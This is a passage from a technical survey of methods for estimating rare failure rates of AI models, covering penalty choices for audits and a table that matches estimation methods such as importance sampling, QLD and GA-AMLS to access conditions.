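Developers should therefore choose the penalty before they see the results. Parulekar and Liu suggest $\alpha = 1.5$ for neutral comparisons, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing a product, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. The last range is very wide. An estimate ten times too low is penalized 100 times as heavily as one ten times too high at $\alpha = 3$, and about 350,000 times as heavily at $\alpha = 6$. Even at $\alpha = 3$, a method that assigned every event a failure probability of 1 would receive a penalty of only about 0.5 per event, less than the penalty for estimates that were all three times too low. An audit with such a penalty needs a separate check that the estimates are informative.

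Redwood could not have used either method to determine whether adversarial training had halved its classifier's failure rate. Even in the most favourable setting, QLD's errors had a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude across tokens. If the errors for the old and new classifiers were independent and of that size, the estimated improvement would typically be wrong by a factor of about seven. Errors for two versions of one classifier may be correlated and so partly cancel, but the token experiments didn't test this.

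### Choosing a method

The table's rates for automatic judges are roughly those at which researchers have tested each method. Its rates for human judges follow from the cost of labels.

| Judge and access | Expected failure rate | Usable method | Usual direction of error | What to report with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People; ordinary outputs only | Above 1 in 10,000 | Naive sampling | None on average, but too high if labellers raise false flags | Number of failures, exact interval, labelling rules |
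| People; ordinary outputs only | Below 1 in 10,000 | Naive sampling, mainly for an upper limit | The limit may be far above the true rate | Sample size and number of failures, even if zero |
| People; generator's weights and output probabilities | Below 1 in 10,000 | Importance sampling, with people labelling what the filter accepts | Too low if the proposal rarely produces some kind of failure | Kinds of failure found, largest weights, results on planted failures |
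| Automatic; prompts and responses only | Above 1 in 10,000 | Splitting over artificial prompts | Too low if the random walk misses a region | Source of the prompts, levels, number of queries |
| Automatic; ability to continue partial answers | Above 1 in 100,000 | Weighted ensemble of Liu and colleagues, which needs no trained proposal | None on average, but single runs scatter widely | Spread between runs, share of runs that return zero |
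| Automatic; weights, one fixed prompt | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion | Importance sampling from a steered or retrained copy | Usually too low, occasionally far too high | 95th-percentile log error on events with known rates, human check of flagged outputs |
| Automatic; weights, known input probabilities | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | ITGIS or MHIS | Too low, often exactly zero | Share of zeros, any curve fitted to the estimates |
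| Automatic; weights, sample of inputs with unknown probabilities | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | QLD if underestimates cost most, GA-AMLS if both directions cost the same | QLD too high; GA-AMLS scattered, sometimes far too low | Both estimates, the chosen penalty, results under other tail assumptions |
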